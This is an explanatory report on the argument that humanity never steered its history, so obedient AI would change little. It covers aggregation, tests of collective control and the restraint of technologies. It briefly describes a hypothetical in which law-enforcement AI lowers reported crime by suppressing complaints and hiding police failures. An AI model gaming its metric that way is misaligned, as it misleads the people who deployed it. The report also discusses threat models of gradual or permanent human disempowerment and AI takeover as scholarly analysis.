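# The objection that humanity never controlled its future, so aligned AI changes little

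## The argument about aligned AI and the objection to it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Many people expect that success would keep humanity in control of its own future. Critics reply that the world could still end up in a state nobody wants, even if every AI system obeyed somebody. A third position, which this report calls *the objection*, responds to these critics that humanity has never steered its future as a whole. On this view, nobody chose the market economy, the nation state or the industrial revolution, so obedient AI systems would take away nothing that people ever had.

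A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or machine, acts. For example, a client is her lawyer's principal, and a company is the principal of the AI system that answers its customers. *Delegation* means handing a task or decision to such an agent. An *intent-aligned* AI, or "aligned AI" for short, tries to do what its principal wants, though it may make honest mistakes. The definition concerns only the principal, so an AI system that tries to help its principal, a cigarette maker, sell more cigarettes counts as aligned.

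In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) give a hypothetical example of what the definition excludes. AI systems for law enforcement have learned to lower the rate of reported crime. As the systems grow more capable, they find ways to do this that have little to do with catching criminals, such as suppressing complaints and hiding police failures. The public figures improve, but crime itself may not. The systems are not aligned, because the people who deployed them wanted less crime. They would be aligned if they tried to reduce crime itself. Both sides of the debate over the objection suppose, for the sake of argument, that engineers have solved the problem of alignment for every system and every principal, and ask what humanity would then control.

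### The composition inference and the composition charge

The hopeful answer rests on a short piece of reasoning, the *composition inference*:

1. Each AI system tries to do what its principal wants.
2. Every principal is a person, or an organisation that people run.
3. So people control each AI system.
4. So humanity controls the overall outcome of what all the AI systems do.

People seldom write the argument out like this. More often they assume it when they use the word "control". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that writers on AI risk often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, without making clear how. The composition inference makes the same unclear link in the optimistic direction, from keeping control of AI systems to keeping control of the world.

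Critics reply with the *composition charge*, named after the fallacy of composition in logic:

1. What is true of each part of a whole need not be true of the whole.
2. That some principal controls each AI system is a fact about the parts. That humanity controls the overall outcome is a claim about the whole.
3. Nothing in the inference connects the two. It contains no premise to the effect that the principals want the same thing, or that their separate instructions add up to a result that any of them would pick.
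4. So the conclusion does not follow.

Some properties carry over from parts to wholes, and others don't. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of light bricks can be very heavy. Control, like weight, seems not to carry over. If one person stands up at a seated concert, she sees better, but the people behind her then have to stand to see past her. Eventually the whole audience is standing, with much the same view as before. Each person controlled whether she stood, but nobody chose that the whole audience should stand, and most of them would rather sit.

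Aligned AI systems could produce the same pattern. Suppose that every job seeker has an AI system that sends polished applications to a thousand employers, and every employer has one that filters them. Each system serves its principal well, and an engineer who inspected them one at a time would find no fault. Yet job seekers are no more likely than before to find a suitable job, because their rivals are also sending a thousand applications, and employers receive far more applications than any of them wanted.

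The charge is only against the reasoning, and the conclusion could still be true. If all the principals could bargain with one another, vote and make agreements that held, humanity might well control the overall outcome. But that control would come from the agreements, and somebody would have to explain how they came about. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a charge of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* when they write that aligning individual systems is not sufficient to prevent *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any AI seizing power.

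### The objection in premises

An *unchosen aggregate* is a large-scale result of many people's actions that nobody chose as a whole. The price of wheat is an ordinary example. Each farmer decides what to plant and each baker decides what to buy, and the price comes out of all those decisions together, though it may ruin the farmer and annoy the baker. Defenders of the objection think that most of history is like the price of wheat:

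1. The large-scale outcomes of human history were unchosen aggregates. People and organisations controlled their own actions at best, and nobody controlled the sum.
2. The composition charge therefore applies to all of human history as much as to a world of aligned AI.
3. So if the charge shows that humanity would lack control in a world of aligned AI, it also shows that humanity has always lacked control.
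4. Anyone who finds that result absurd must admit that the charge proves too much. Anyone who accepts it must admit that aligned AI would leave humanity where it already was.
5. Either way, the charge gives no reason to think that aligned AI would cost humanity any control.

An argument "proves too much" when the same reasoning, applied to another case, would establish something its supporters reject. A critic who warns people that they will lose control presumably believes that they have some control now. If the critic's standard is so strict that no human society ever met it, then failing to meet it is not specific to AI. Chin and colleagues include in their survey the argument that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it, which they credit to Lee (2021).

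Defenders of the objection usually want a bolder conclusion than the fifth line, that aligned AI changes little. This requires a further premise, that two worlds nobody chose are alike in everything else that matters for control. The concert shows why this premise is open to doubt. Suppose the audiences in two halls have ended up standing, though neither chose to. In the first hall, somebody shouts "sit down" and people sit. In the second, people can't do this because the staff have removed the chairs. *Collective control* can therefore mean people's ability to choose an outcome together or their ability to change an outcome they dislike. The objection's historical claim is about the ability to choose. Whether people in the past also lacked the ability to change what they disliked is a separate and important question.

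### Garfinkel's version

The clearest statement of the historical claim is *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. The post discusses Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a future society of computer-emulated minds, so Garfinkel wrote it some time after 2016.

Garfinkel begins by noting that people used to talk about AI wiping humanity out quickly, but increasingly talk about "humanity losing control of its future". He finds the phrase unclear, because in a fairly strong sense humanity never had that control. Looking back ten thousand years, he writes, no one decided that settled farming would supplant hunting and gathering, that more and more complex states would arise, that slavery would become common, that disease would take off, or that social hierarchies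 and gender divisions would grow stricter. He thinks the same of the transition to the modern world, which nobody chose in any meaningful way and perhaps nobody understood. He argues that "no generation ever really gets to choose the future" as long as strong competitive pressures or substantial random drift remain.

Farming is the clearest example of how competition can do this without anyone's consent. Guive Assadi explains how it spread in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper that Garfinkel supervised. Farming produced more food from a piece of land than foraging did, so farming societies could support more people. When their growing populations brought them into conflict with foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers then had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers,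 and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they had been offered it. Jared Diamond once called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi says it was not really a mistake because no one chose it.

Clarke and Whittlestone say that a technical, institutional or cultural innovation that gives a competitive advantage is very likely to spread, whatever people think of it. States that did not industrialise soon fell behind those that did, which put pressure on them to industrialise even at the expense of values they held. Foresight alone would not have helped much either. In a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well, with a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today. He answers that it is not clear the man could have done very much.

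The history is less uniform than the slogan "humanity never had control" suggests. Garfinkel mentions the early Christians as a group with a lasting influence. When a commenter pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, he called it a good example and agreed that cultural differences can matter a great deal and persist for more than a thousand years. He still thinks technology and economics matter more over long spans. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much as it did from the average society of 10,000 BC. He more or less admits that this estimate is an intuition, and it would be hard to test.

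*The Choice Transition*, an essay on whether deliberate steering could ever become the main force in history, offers a different qualification. It accepts that large forces emerge from human interaction without anybody choosing them, and notes that today's world does not look much like what people in the 1870s hoped for. But it argues that the barriers to steering are a matter of degree, since people have some foresight, some preferences about the long run and some ability to coordinate. If that is right, the objection's first premise is too blunt, because a society with only a little control can still lose it.

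Garfinkel does not conclude that aligned AI changes little. He replaces the phrase about losing control with three sharper versions of the worry, and he believes each could come true even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend. He compares this to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control, which failed much more because of politics than because of how engineers had designed the bomb. He describes his complaint about wording as somewhat pedantic in the discussion under the post, and denies that he is playing down the concerns behind it. He writes that AI could lead to a future that is "super alienating and bad", and that the change could be much worse by present-day values than the arrival of farming was by foragers' values. He wants people to separate the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether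 they will have less freedom to choose it.

Garfinkel also thinks that anyone who assumed that solving alignment was close to sufficient for human control should, in light of his point, expect less from technical alignment research, and that research on coordination might become relatively more valuable. This lesson fits poorly with how defenders of the objection use his history. They take the fact that humanity did not choose its past as a reason to stop worrying about the failure of the composition inference, while he takes it as a reason to distrust the inference.

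Others who accept this history also resist the complacent reading of it. Clarke and Whittlestone think that competitive pressure has largely determined the future so far, but that AI could still destroy humanity's potential to gain control later. Assadi questions how far the past is a guide. For most of history, the technology for a world government able to solve global coordination problems did not exist, so people's past failure to choose their future together is weak evidence about what they will do once they have the means.

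### Ferguson, Hayek and Runciman

The idea that societies take shape without a designer is much older than the debate about AI. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, first published in 1767, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson observed that people who try to remove inconveniences or gain some near advantage arrive at ends they did not foresee. In a phrase still quoted today, he wrote that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Heath (2014), in *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order*, finds the same idea in Bernard Mandeville, David Hume and Adam Smith. He also finds it odd that Ferguson ends the sentence with a reference to the memoirs of Cardinal de Retz, who believed that great men could influence the course of history. Read strictly, Ferguson's words do not rule out such influence.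 In the twentieth century the economist Friedrich Hayek shortened the phrase into the title of an essay and, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Adam Ferguson’s great insight* recounts, applied the idea to markets under the name of spontaneous order. Hayek chiefly had beneficial outcomes in mind, whereas Garfinkel's list includes slavery and disease. The objection relies only on the description of how such things arise, not on Hayek's approval of the results.

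The political theorist David Runciman reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that states and corporations are artificial agents and that they are in charge, whereas Ferguson and Hayek saw order without anyone in charge. He counts them as artificial agents because people built them, they can act and decide as units, and they outlast their members. On his account, humanity handed much of its control to them long before anyone built a computer. If he is right, people already live in a world where powerful artificial agents shape human lives, and this version of the objection fits AI more closely than the example of wheat prices does.

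Runciman's older agents nevertheless had human parts. A state needed soldiers who would fire and taxpayers who would pay, and a company needed staff and customers. *Feedback through participation* is the pressure that keeps a system tied to human needs because the system depends on people to work, pay, fight, buy and obey. *Means of correction* are the ways people can change a system's course, such as voting, striking, refusing orders, withholding money, understanding the system or switching it off. One answer to the objection is that people corrected the unchosen systems of the past through the humans inside them, and a system that runs on AI could lack that check even if each of its parts is loyal. The other is that delegating to AI may also remove the remaining means of correction, leaving people unable to undo an outcome they dislike.

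## Conceptual analysis: what it would mean for humanity to control an outcome

Whether humanity ever controlled its future depends partly on what counts as control, which people on both sides of this debate often leave undefined. Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set attainable goals whose fulfilment is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition can apply to one person or a whole species. A king who orders the sun to rise every morning always gets his way, but he doesn't control the sunrise, because it would have happened without the order. Similarly, people today may be richer and healthier than their ancestors, and glad of it, through luck rather than because anybody steered towards that result.

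Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree, and as dependent on who is supposed to have it and over what. This makes it harder to say what control would mean for humanity as a whole. The engineer Edward Lee, who defends a version of the objection in his essay *Are We Losing Control?*, finds it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. He is right if control requires a single plan that everybody follows. But people who talk about humanity's control may mean something more modest, and they could be using any of at least four tests.

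### Four tests of collective control

On the *unanimity test*, humanity controls an outcome if it comes about whenever everybody wants it. People have often failed this test. A concert audience may all stay standing even though everyone would rather sit. Two countries in an arms race may both wish that neither had the weapons but have no way to act on that wish together. A looser version requires only that the outcome comes about whenever everybody wants it and does their part, and people have nearly always passed that version. If everyone alive in 1800 had refused factory work, there would have been no factories. A world of aligned AI would also pass the looser version, because the systems would stop once all their principals told them to. It would fail the strict version wherever rivals could not agree, just as the past did, so neither version of the test distinguishes that world from the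 past.

On the *majority test*, people control an outcome if it comes about whenever most of them want it. Suppose that most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model. They might not get their way, because the courts protect the company's legal rights. A supermajority of, say, two thirds would have a better chance, but it couldn't be sure of success and couldn't act quickly. Sceptics conclude from cases like this that ordinary people lacked control long before AI, since wealth and power were already concentrated.

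The usual answer is that a supermajority can legislate if it cares enough. In the United States, members of Congress who want to be re-elected have a reason to vote for what a large majority of their voters demand. The president will probably belong to the same majority and sign the law, and two thirds of both houses can override a veto if he doesn't. A supermajority that left out everyone who is rich or well connected would fail, but this would show that some humans have more power than others, not that humans as a group have none. Sceptics reply that this answer assumes voters and officials want the same things, and that unequal power is one reason they often don't. Statistical studies can measure how closely policy follows public opinion. Whatever they find, the past does badly on the majority test, because most people who ever lived had no vote and no legislature has ever made laws for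 humanity as a whole.

Majority rule also has a logical difficulty, which the American political scientist William Riker pressed in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, illustrates it with a country at war. Doves prefer peace, then the present policy, then escalation. Centrists prefer the present policy, then escalation, then peace. A third group, who want all or nothing, prefer escalation, then peace, then the present policy. If any two of these groups make a majority, then one majority prefers escalation to peace, another prefers peace to the present policy, and another prefers the present policy to escalation. Whatever the government does, most citizens would rather it had done something else. Riker thought that politics was generally like this, so that the outcome of a vote depends on the voting procedure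 as well as on what people want, and he called such outcomes arbitrary. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains that Riker meant they cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, replied that these problems are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter. He went through the historical cases in which politicians had supposedly manipulated the order of votes, and argued that in each one the manipulation either did not happen or has very weak evidence behind it. Dowding considers this the finest part of the book but thinks that Riker's main theoretical point survives. Ingham thinks that Mackie overstates his case, because when a group whose members like compromises has to divide a budget among three purposes, some majority will almost always prefer a different division, whichever one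 is chosen.

If Riker is right, nobody can apply the majority test in some cases, because there is no one thing that the majority wants. Raising the threshold doesn't fully solve this. Ingham notes that whatever the group picks, there may be another option that all but one voter would prefer, if there are at least as many options as voters. Defenders of the objection may welcome this as evidence that even democracies never choose their future. But Riker, who thought the will of the people was an empty phrase, still valued elections because voters could use them to remove officials, a power he described as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

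Others have been less careful. Mackie recalls that in graduate school, someone who knew a great deal about China told him that Riker, and the economist Kenneth Arrow on whose theorem Riker built, had shown democracy to be arbitrary and meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship by the Communist Party. The reasoning is that the people never really choose, so they would lose little without a vote. The inference that aligned AI changes little because humanity did not choose its past is much the same.

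Riker's popular veto is an example of the *reversal test*, on which people control an outcome if they can change it when they dislike it, however it came about. The test is too weak if "can" only means that a reversal is possible. Ingham imagines an election in which the incumbent loses only if a majority votes against him and a hundred dice then all come up six. His removal is possible, but the voters don't have the power to bring it about. Ingham therefore suggests that citizens can remove an official only if the members of any majority could act together in a way that ensures he goes. Citizens with this power may still not control policy. In another of Ingham's examples, voters can dismiss their rulers whenever they like, but every candidate comes from one privileged class and favours the same unpopular policies, so replacing the rulers changes nothing about the policies. People who can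 switch off any one company's AI system would be in a similar position if a rival's system then did the same thing.

Two recent works on AI apply a reversal test of this kind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI would not count, nor would a temporary loss of control. The word "realistic" excludes powers that exist only on paper. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) gives reasons why the power to switch systems off might exist only on paper. A shutdown could mean giving up too much, those who keep a human veto could become uncompetitive, and people might never coordinate well enough to use the power.

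People have been able to reverse some changes that nobody chose, but not others. Foragers whose land had filled up with farmers could not undo the change. Garfinkel lists slavery among the things that nobody decided on, but governments later outlawed it almost everywhere. Chin and colleagues give an example on the scale of the whole species. Nobody chose to damage the ozone layer, but after people detected that chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually been recovering.

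The *influence test* is the weakest of the four. It requires only that people's wishes make some difference to what happens, and nearly all of history passes it. Nobody chooses the price of wheat, which results from many people's separate decisions, but it would have been lower if people had preferred rice. Lee accepts that people have this much influence. He writes that they can "nudge" the development of technology through incentives and penalties, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker.

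Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses a notion close to this one. He calls humanity *disenfranchised* to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Humanity avoids disenfranchisement if humans play a central role in the decisions, whether through a democratic vote or the whims of a single dictator. His paper concerns AI systems that seize power for themselves, but his definition has an awkward consequence when AI systems are obedient. If a single person commanded every AI system on Earth, humanity would not be disenfranchised, though nearly every human would be powerless. The influence test therefore has to specify whose wishes count and how much difference they make. Bales also mentions that AI systems could shape what people want. People's wishes would then still affect the outcome, but it would be odd to call that control.

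The claim that humanity never had control is therefore close to true under the majority test, false under the influence test, and true of only some outcomes under the reversal test. Showing that people lacked control under the most demanding test doesn't show that they have no control to lose under the others.

### Why the objection concedes the composition charge

The objection depends on the composition charge being correct, although it looks like a rebuttal of it. A form of inference is invalid if its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Defenders of the objection say that history is full of such cases for the composition inference, since people, from farmers to kings, controlled their own actions and nobody controlled the combined result. If so, the critics have thousands of years of counterexamples, and the defenders have given no reason to expect control of the parts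 to add up to control of the whole when the parts are AI systems.

Defenders of the objection might answer that they never meant to defend the inference from individual to collective control, only to show that the charge against it proves too much. But the charge is that the inference is invalid, which does not show that humanity lacks control. Applied to the past, it implies only that if people had some control over the ozone layer, this was not merely because each of them controlled their own fridge. It was also because scientists measured the ozone and governments made an agreement and kept it. That conclusion is not absurd, and the claim that does sound absurd, that humanity has always lacked control, comes from the defenders' own historical premise.

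Lee's essay both states the objection and rejects the inference from good parts to a good whole. On the objection, Lee writes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He also considers the suggestion that engineers should learn ethics. He thinks it naive to believe that bad outcomes would not occur if all technologists behaved ethically, because technology and culture shape each other in ways that are much too complex. *Are We In Control?* (2024) repeats that even if every design decision is ethical, this gives little assurance about the results. Lee is writing about ethics rather than alignment, but the inference is the same in both cases.

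### Two readings of "changes little"

Once both sides agree that the composition inference fails, they are left with a comparison between the world before aligned AI and the world after it. "Aligned AI changes little" can then mean either of two things:

- Aligned AI would not give humanity any collective control that it lacked before.
- Aligned AI would not take away any collective control that humanity had before.

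Critics argue, roughly, that aligned AI would give humanity no new control over its future. This may be too pessimistic, because aligned systems might help people negotiate or check that others are keeping an agreement, and humanity could gain some control that way. But the gain would come from how people used the systems, and alignment alone would not guarantee it.

The reassuring claim, that AI takes nothing away, does not follow from the history. Defenders of the objection also need the premise that people in a world of aligned AI would keep whatever influence and means of correction they had in a past they did not choose. That premise is about the future, so evidence that farming was unplanned cannot support it.

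### A ruler, an order and a thousand staff

An example with invented numbers shows how two systems can both lack a collective controller and still behave quite differently. A ruler is considering a harmful order, such as seizing the harvest of a province that supports his rival. The order would gain him 10 units of whatever he cares about. He needs 1,000 staff to carry it out, and he loses 0.05 units to delay and embarrassment for each one who refuses. If 30% refuse, he loses 15 units over the 300 refusals, which is more than the 10 he would gain, so he does better not to give the order.

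Now suppose he replaces the staff with 1,000 AI systems aligned to him. They try to do what he wants, so none of them refuses. He keeps the whole gain of 10, and the province loses its harvest. The ruler and the order are the same as before, and every AI system works as its designers intended.

When a share *r* of the staff refuses, the cost is 1,000 × 0.05 × *r*, or 50*r*, which leaves the ruler with 10 − 50*r*. He breaks even when *r* is 0.2.

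| Share of staff refusing | Refusals | Cost to the ruler | What he is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (obedient AI) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 300 | 15 | −5 |
| 40% | 400 | 20 | −10 |

In the human system, feedback through participation requires no collective choice, and nobody controls the outcome as a whole. The 300 who refuse need not have met or agreed on anything. One thinks the order is wrong, another has cousins in the province, and a third expects the ruler to fall soon and doesn't want to be put on trial afterwards. Their separate decisions keep the harvest where it is, but nobody chooses that combined result, just as nobody chooses the price of wheat. The inhabitants of the province may never learn how close they came to losing the harvest, because a ruler who expects 300 refusals won't give the order.

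The ruler also doesn't have to replace everyone. If 30% of the remaining humans would still refuse, replacing a share *a* of the staff with obedient AI reduces his loss from refusals from 15 to 15 × (1 − *a*), which falls below 10 once he has replaced more than a third. Most of his staff would still be human, and the same proportion of them would still object, but the loss they caused would be too small to stop him.

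The example also shows when the objection would be right. If only 10% of human staff refuse, the order is profitable whether or not the ruler has AI. Aligned AI makes it more profitable, but the harvest would have been lost anyway. The objection also holds if the prize is large enough. With 1,000 staff and a cost of 0.05 each, even a unanimous refusal costs only 50, so no amount of disobedience makes an order worth 60 unprofitable. People also refuse good orders. Officials who take bribes from a factory may refuse to enforce a law against polluting the river, and if enough of them do, the law fails. Whether real officials and soldiers refuse often enough to matter is a question for experiments and history.

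One possible solution is to build AI staff that refuse harmful orders. Such systems would not be fully aligned with the ruler, who wants them to obey, so this solution gives up some intent alignment to restore a check on him. The check might not be the same one, because human officials have different reasons for refusing and different breaking points, whereas copies of one model are likely to all refuse or all obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI systems could permit the kind of disobedience that humans were capable of. It adds that if a weapon is too dangerous to allow for disobedience, one should ask whether anyone ought to build it at all.

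### What humanity could still lose

None of Garfinkel's three sharper versions of the worry about losing control presupposes that humanity ever chose its future:

- Even the most powerful individuals might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in, because an unusually large share of their preferences goes unfulfilled.
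- Humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating strongly and then making some of the results permanent.

Garfinkel explains the loss of personal influence with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have much less control over their own lives. Bales similarly calls people *incapacitated* when they lose the power to build good lives for themselves, for instance by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. Someone can lose that power without ever having had a say in where civilisation was going. Garfinkel's wording implies that even the most powerful people have little influence, which leaves out cases where only some people lose it. A ruler with a thousand obedient AI systems has more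 influence than before, though everyone else in his country may have less.

Dissatisfaction is a different worry because it concerns how well things turn out rather than who decides. People with no influence could, by luck, still get everything they wanted. Dissatisfaction still matters to the claim that aligned AI changes little, because two equally unchosen worlds can differ enormously in how much their inhabitants like them. For example, the province robbed of its harvest faces hunger while the concert audience does not, though both are stuck with an outcome that nobody chose as a whole.

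The missed-opportunity argument comes closest to answering the objection directly. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the generation that took control would have chosen a better future than the one that would have arrived anyway, a condition the argument's supporters sometimes forget. A generation with poor judgement and the power to make its choices permanent could do more harm than competition and drift.

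In the discussion under his post, a participant credits a commenter called Pablo with the suggestion that AI could cause humanity to lose the *potential* to control its future, which could happen even if humanity never had actual control. Similarly, a woman who has never left her country loses the option to travel abroad when the government takes away her passport, even if her daily life doesn't change. Lee is right that people can't lose what they don't have, but this doesn't settle whether AI could cause a loss, because humanity may have the potential for control.

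Another commenter proposed a stronger version, in which humanity has never had meaningful control, AI will take control one way or another, and shaping that transition is therefore humanity's first and last opportunity to gain control. The commenter admitted that this is less likely than the transition being one opportunity among several, but thought the stakes might be high enough to justify basing most work on AI risk on that assumption.

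These comments concern misaligned AI or a future in which AI is in charge, so they may not apply to obedient systems. If AI were aligned, something else would have to destroy humanity's potential to control its future. Obedient systems might, for example, make rival governments so secure that none ever again had a reason to bargain, or so dependent on AI that none could safely stop using it. Defenders of the objection can also argue that if people had ten thousand years to take control of their future and never did, perhaps the chance was too remote for its loss to matter. The ozone agreement is some evidence against that, since it shows that governments can sometimes act together on a problem that affects everyone. But it concerned one group of chemicals, and taking control of the future would mean doing something similar for technologies that give a much larger advantage to whoever refuses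 to stop.

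## Historical cases: changes nobody chose and technologies societies restrained

Garfinkel observed that nobody chose farming or the early state, but people might still have been able to stop or redirect such changes if they disliked them. Some writers think they could not have, at least when a change gave a large advantage to whoever adopted it. Their opponents point to technologies that people did restrain, such as the chemicals restricted by the ozone agreement, though that case is weak evidence about AI if people only give up what they can easily do without.

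### Hanson's argument from cultural change

Robin Hanson, the economist whose book Garfinkel was discussing, made a related argument in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Many people feared that future AI systems would not share human values, and some wanted to pause AI development until engineers had solved the problem. Hanson answered that people's own descendants were never going to share their values either:

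1. Humans are culturally plastic, so members of the same species can grow up with very different values, beliefs and habits.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at a pace that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
3. Past trends and current theories suggest that technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so.
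4. So people's descendants will probably have very different values before long. If this happens fast enough, they will live alongside the people whose values they have abandoned, and they will be the stronger side in any conflict.

At fifty times the present pace, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. A woman who stopped keeping up with the world at thirty would, by forty, find it as strange as a subject of Henry VIII would find modern London. Hanson compares this future with one that people fear, in which a single AI system might rapidly improve itself and kill everyone. He grants that the AI would change things faster and be less likely to leave obsolete humans their property. But he doubts that it matters much whether the strangers who inherit the world are machines or our great-grandchildren.

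The argument depends heavily on its third step, which is a forecast. If AI is what makes everything fifty times faster, Hanson's reasoning doesn't support the view that AI changes little, because AI would fit centuries of unchosen change into a single lifetime. Hanson says his conclusion holds even without AI, but he names no other cause of the acceleration.

Hanson's examples also count against the claim that people have never had any control. He thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had understood what was coming. He believes the public more or less did this with nuclear energy about fifty years ago, and more recently with human genetic engineering. He regrets both decisions, and he worries that people who get a clear view of a future full of AI will stop that too, and then whatever comes next. That worry makes sense only if people can stop progress.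 On his account, people let history run on because they didn't know where it was going, not because they were powerless to stop it.

### The stream and the ship's captain

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that people can control any technology that matters. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They write that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than like the ship's captain people often imagine, who can choose a destination and steer round storms. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. On this view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides.

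Part of their evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues think the same has happened with AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Such cases show that no single inventor was indispensable, but not that a society which disliked the invention would have had to use it.

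The other evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than ten thousand years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigated fields, cities with streets in a grid around public squares, dyed cotton clothes, money, great stone buildings, and a monarch with nobles, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which separate societies can each arrive at, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved similar eyes.

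Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs and other Mesoamericans knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but made no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built a paved road that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles, yet had no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago finds the explanation inadequate, because people could have pushed carts themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but only used them to carry loads on their backs. He also mentions Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years. He argues that either these societies had some choice about which technologies to pursue, or the best solution to a problem doesn't always appear. Either possibility counts against the claim that the order of inventions is fixed.

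The conquest of the Aztecs supports the objection better than the list of similarities does. Within about two years of landing, Cortés and his local allies had taken the Aztec capital, helped by smallpox, steel weapons and horses. The two societies had not developed the same technologies by the time they met, and the one with better weapons conquered the other.

### How competition selects technologies

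In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety and governance, turned this pattern into a theory he called *military–economic adaptationism*. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained it using an old saying that technology doesn't force people to do anything and merely opens a door. Dafoe agrees, but adds that military and economic competition then forces people through.

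In the process he describes, a new technology appears, and most groups are free to ignore it until one group uses it to gain an advantage. The others must then adopt it or gradually lose their resources to that group. Nobody has to want this result, and it can come about even if everybody would have preferred that the technology had never appeared. Assadi describes the same process in explaining how farmers displaced foragers.

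Many historians of technology reject this sort of theory, because when they look closely at any invention they find people arguing, changing their minds and making choices. Early bicycles, for example, could have developed into something quite different. Dafoe thinks these historians are right about the details, but that their methods are poorly suited to explaining patterns that last decades or centuries. He gives the example of Germany and Japan, whose economies were devastated in the Second World War but returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade. In his view, an effort in one direction can provoke an equal effort against it, so history is not simply the sum of what everyone tries to do.

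Dafoe's theory applies only where there is competition, which limits how far it supports the objection. Japan's rulers shut out most foreign trade and technology for over two centuries, and the country did fairly well until American warships arrived in 1853 and it had to industrialise quickly. This history supports the theory, since Japan could hold out only until a rival threatened it. It also implies that governments which agreed to compete less would have more choice about technology. Dafoe doesn't think everything is settled in advance. He told 80,000 Hours that in a crisis a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people, and he gave this as a reason for advising the leaders of an AI company.

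### Four technologies and their substitutes

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have sometimes held a technology back. They write that the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, but that this proves little because people could still heat their homes with coal, oil or gas. They think the true test is a technology that does something nothing else can do. They list several failed attempts at restraint. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed within five years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but can't forgo it altogether if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

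The protection of the ozone layer is the clearest success in restraining a technology. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. American consumers began to avoid sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they later tightened this to a nearly complete ban. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Every country in the United Nations has now joined, and the world's use of the substances the treaty controls has fallen by about 98% since 1990.

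People used several means to protect the ozone layer from CFCs, including science, consumer boycotts and law. Cheap substitutes explain much of their success, because other gases can cool a refrigerator for only a little more money. But for many uses the substitutes were not ready in 1987, and chemical companies had little reason to develop them until they expected a ban. The treaty therefore helped create the substitutes that made it easy to comply with. Keeping CFCs would not have given any country a military advantage, so we can learn little from this case about technologies that do.

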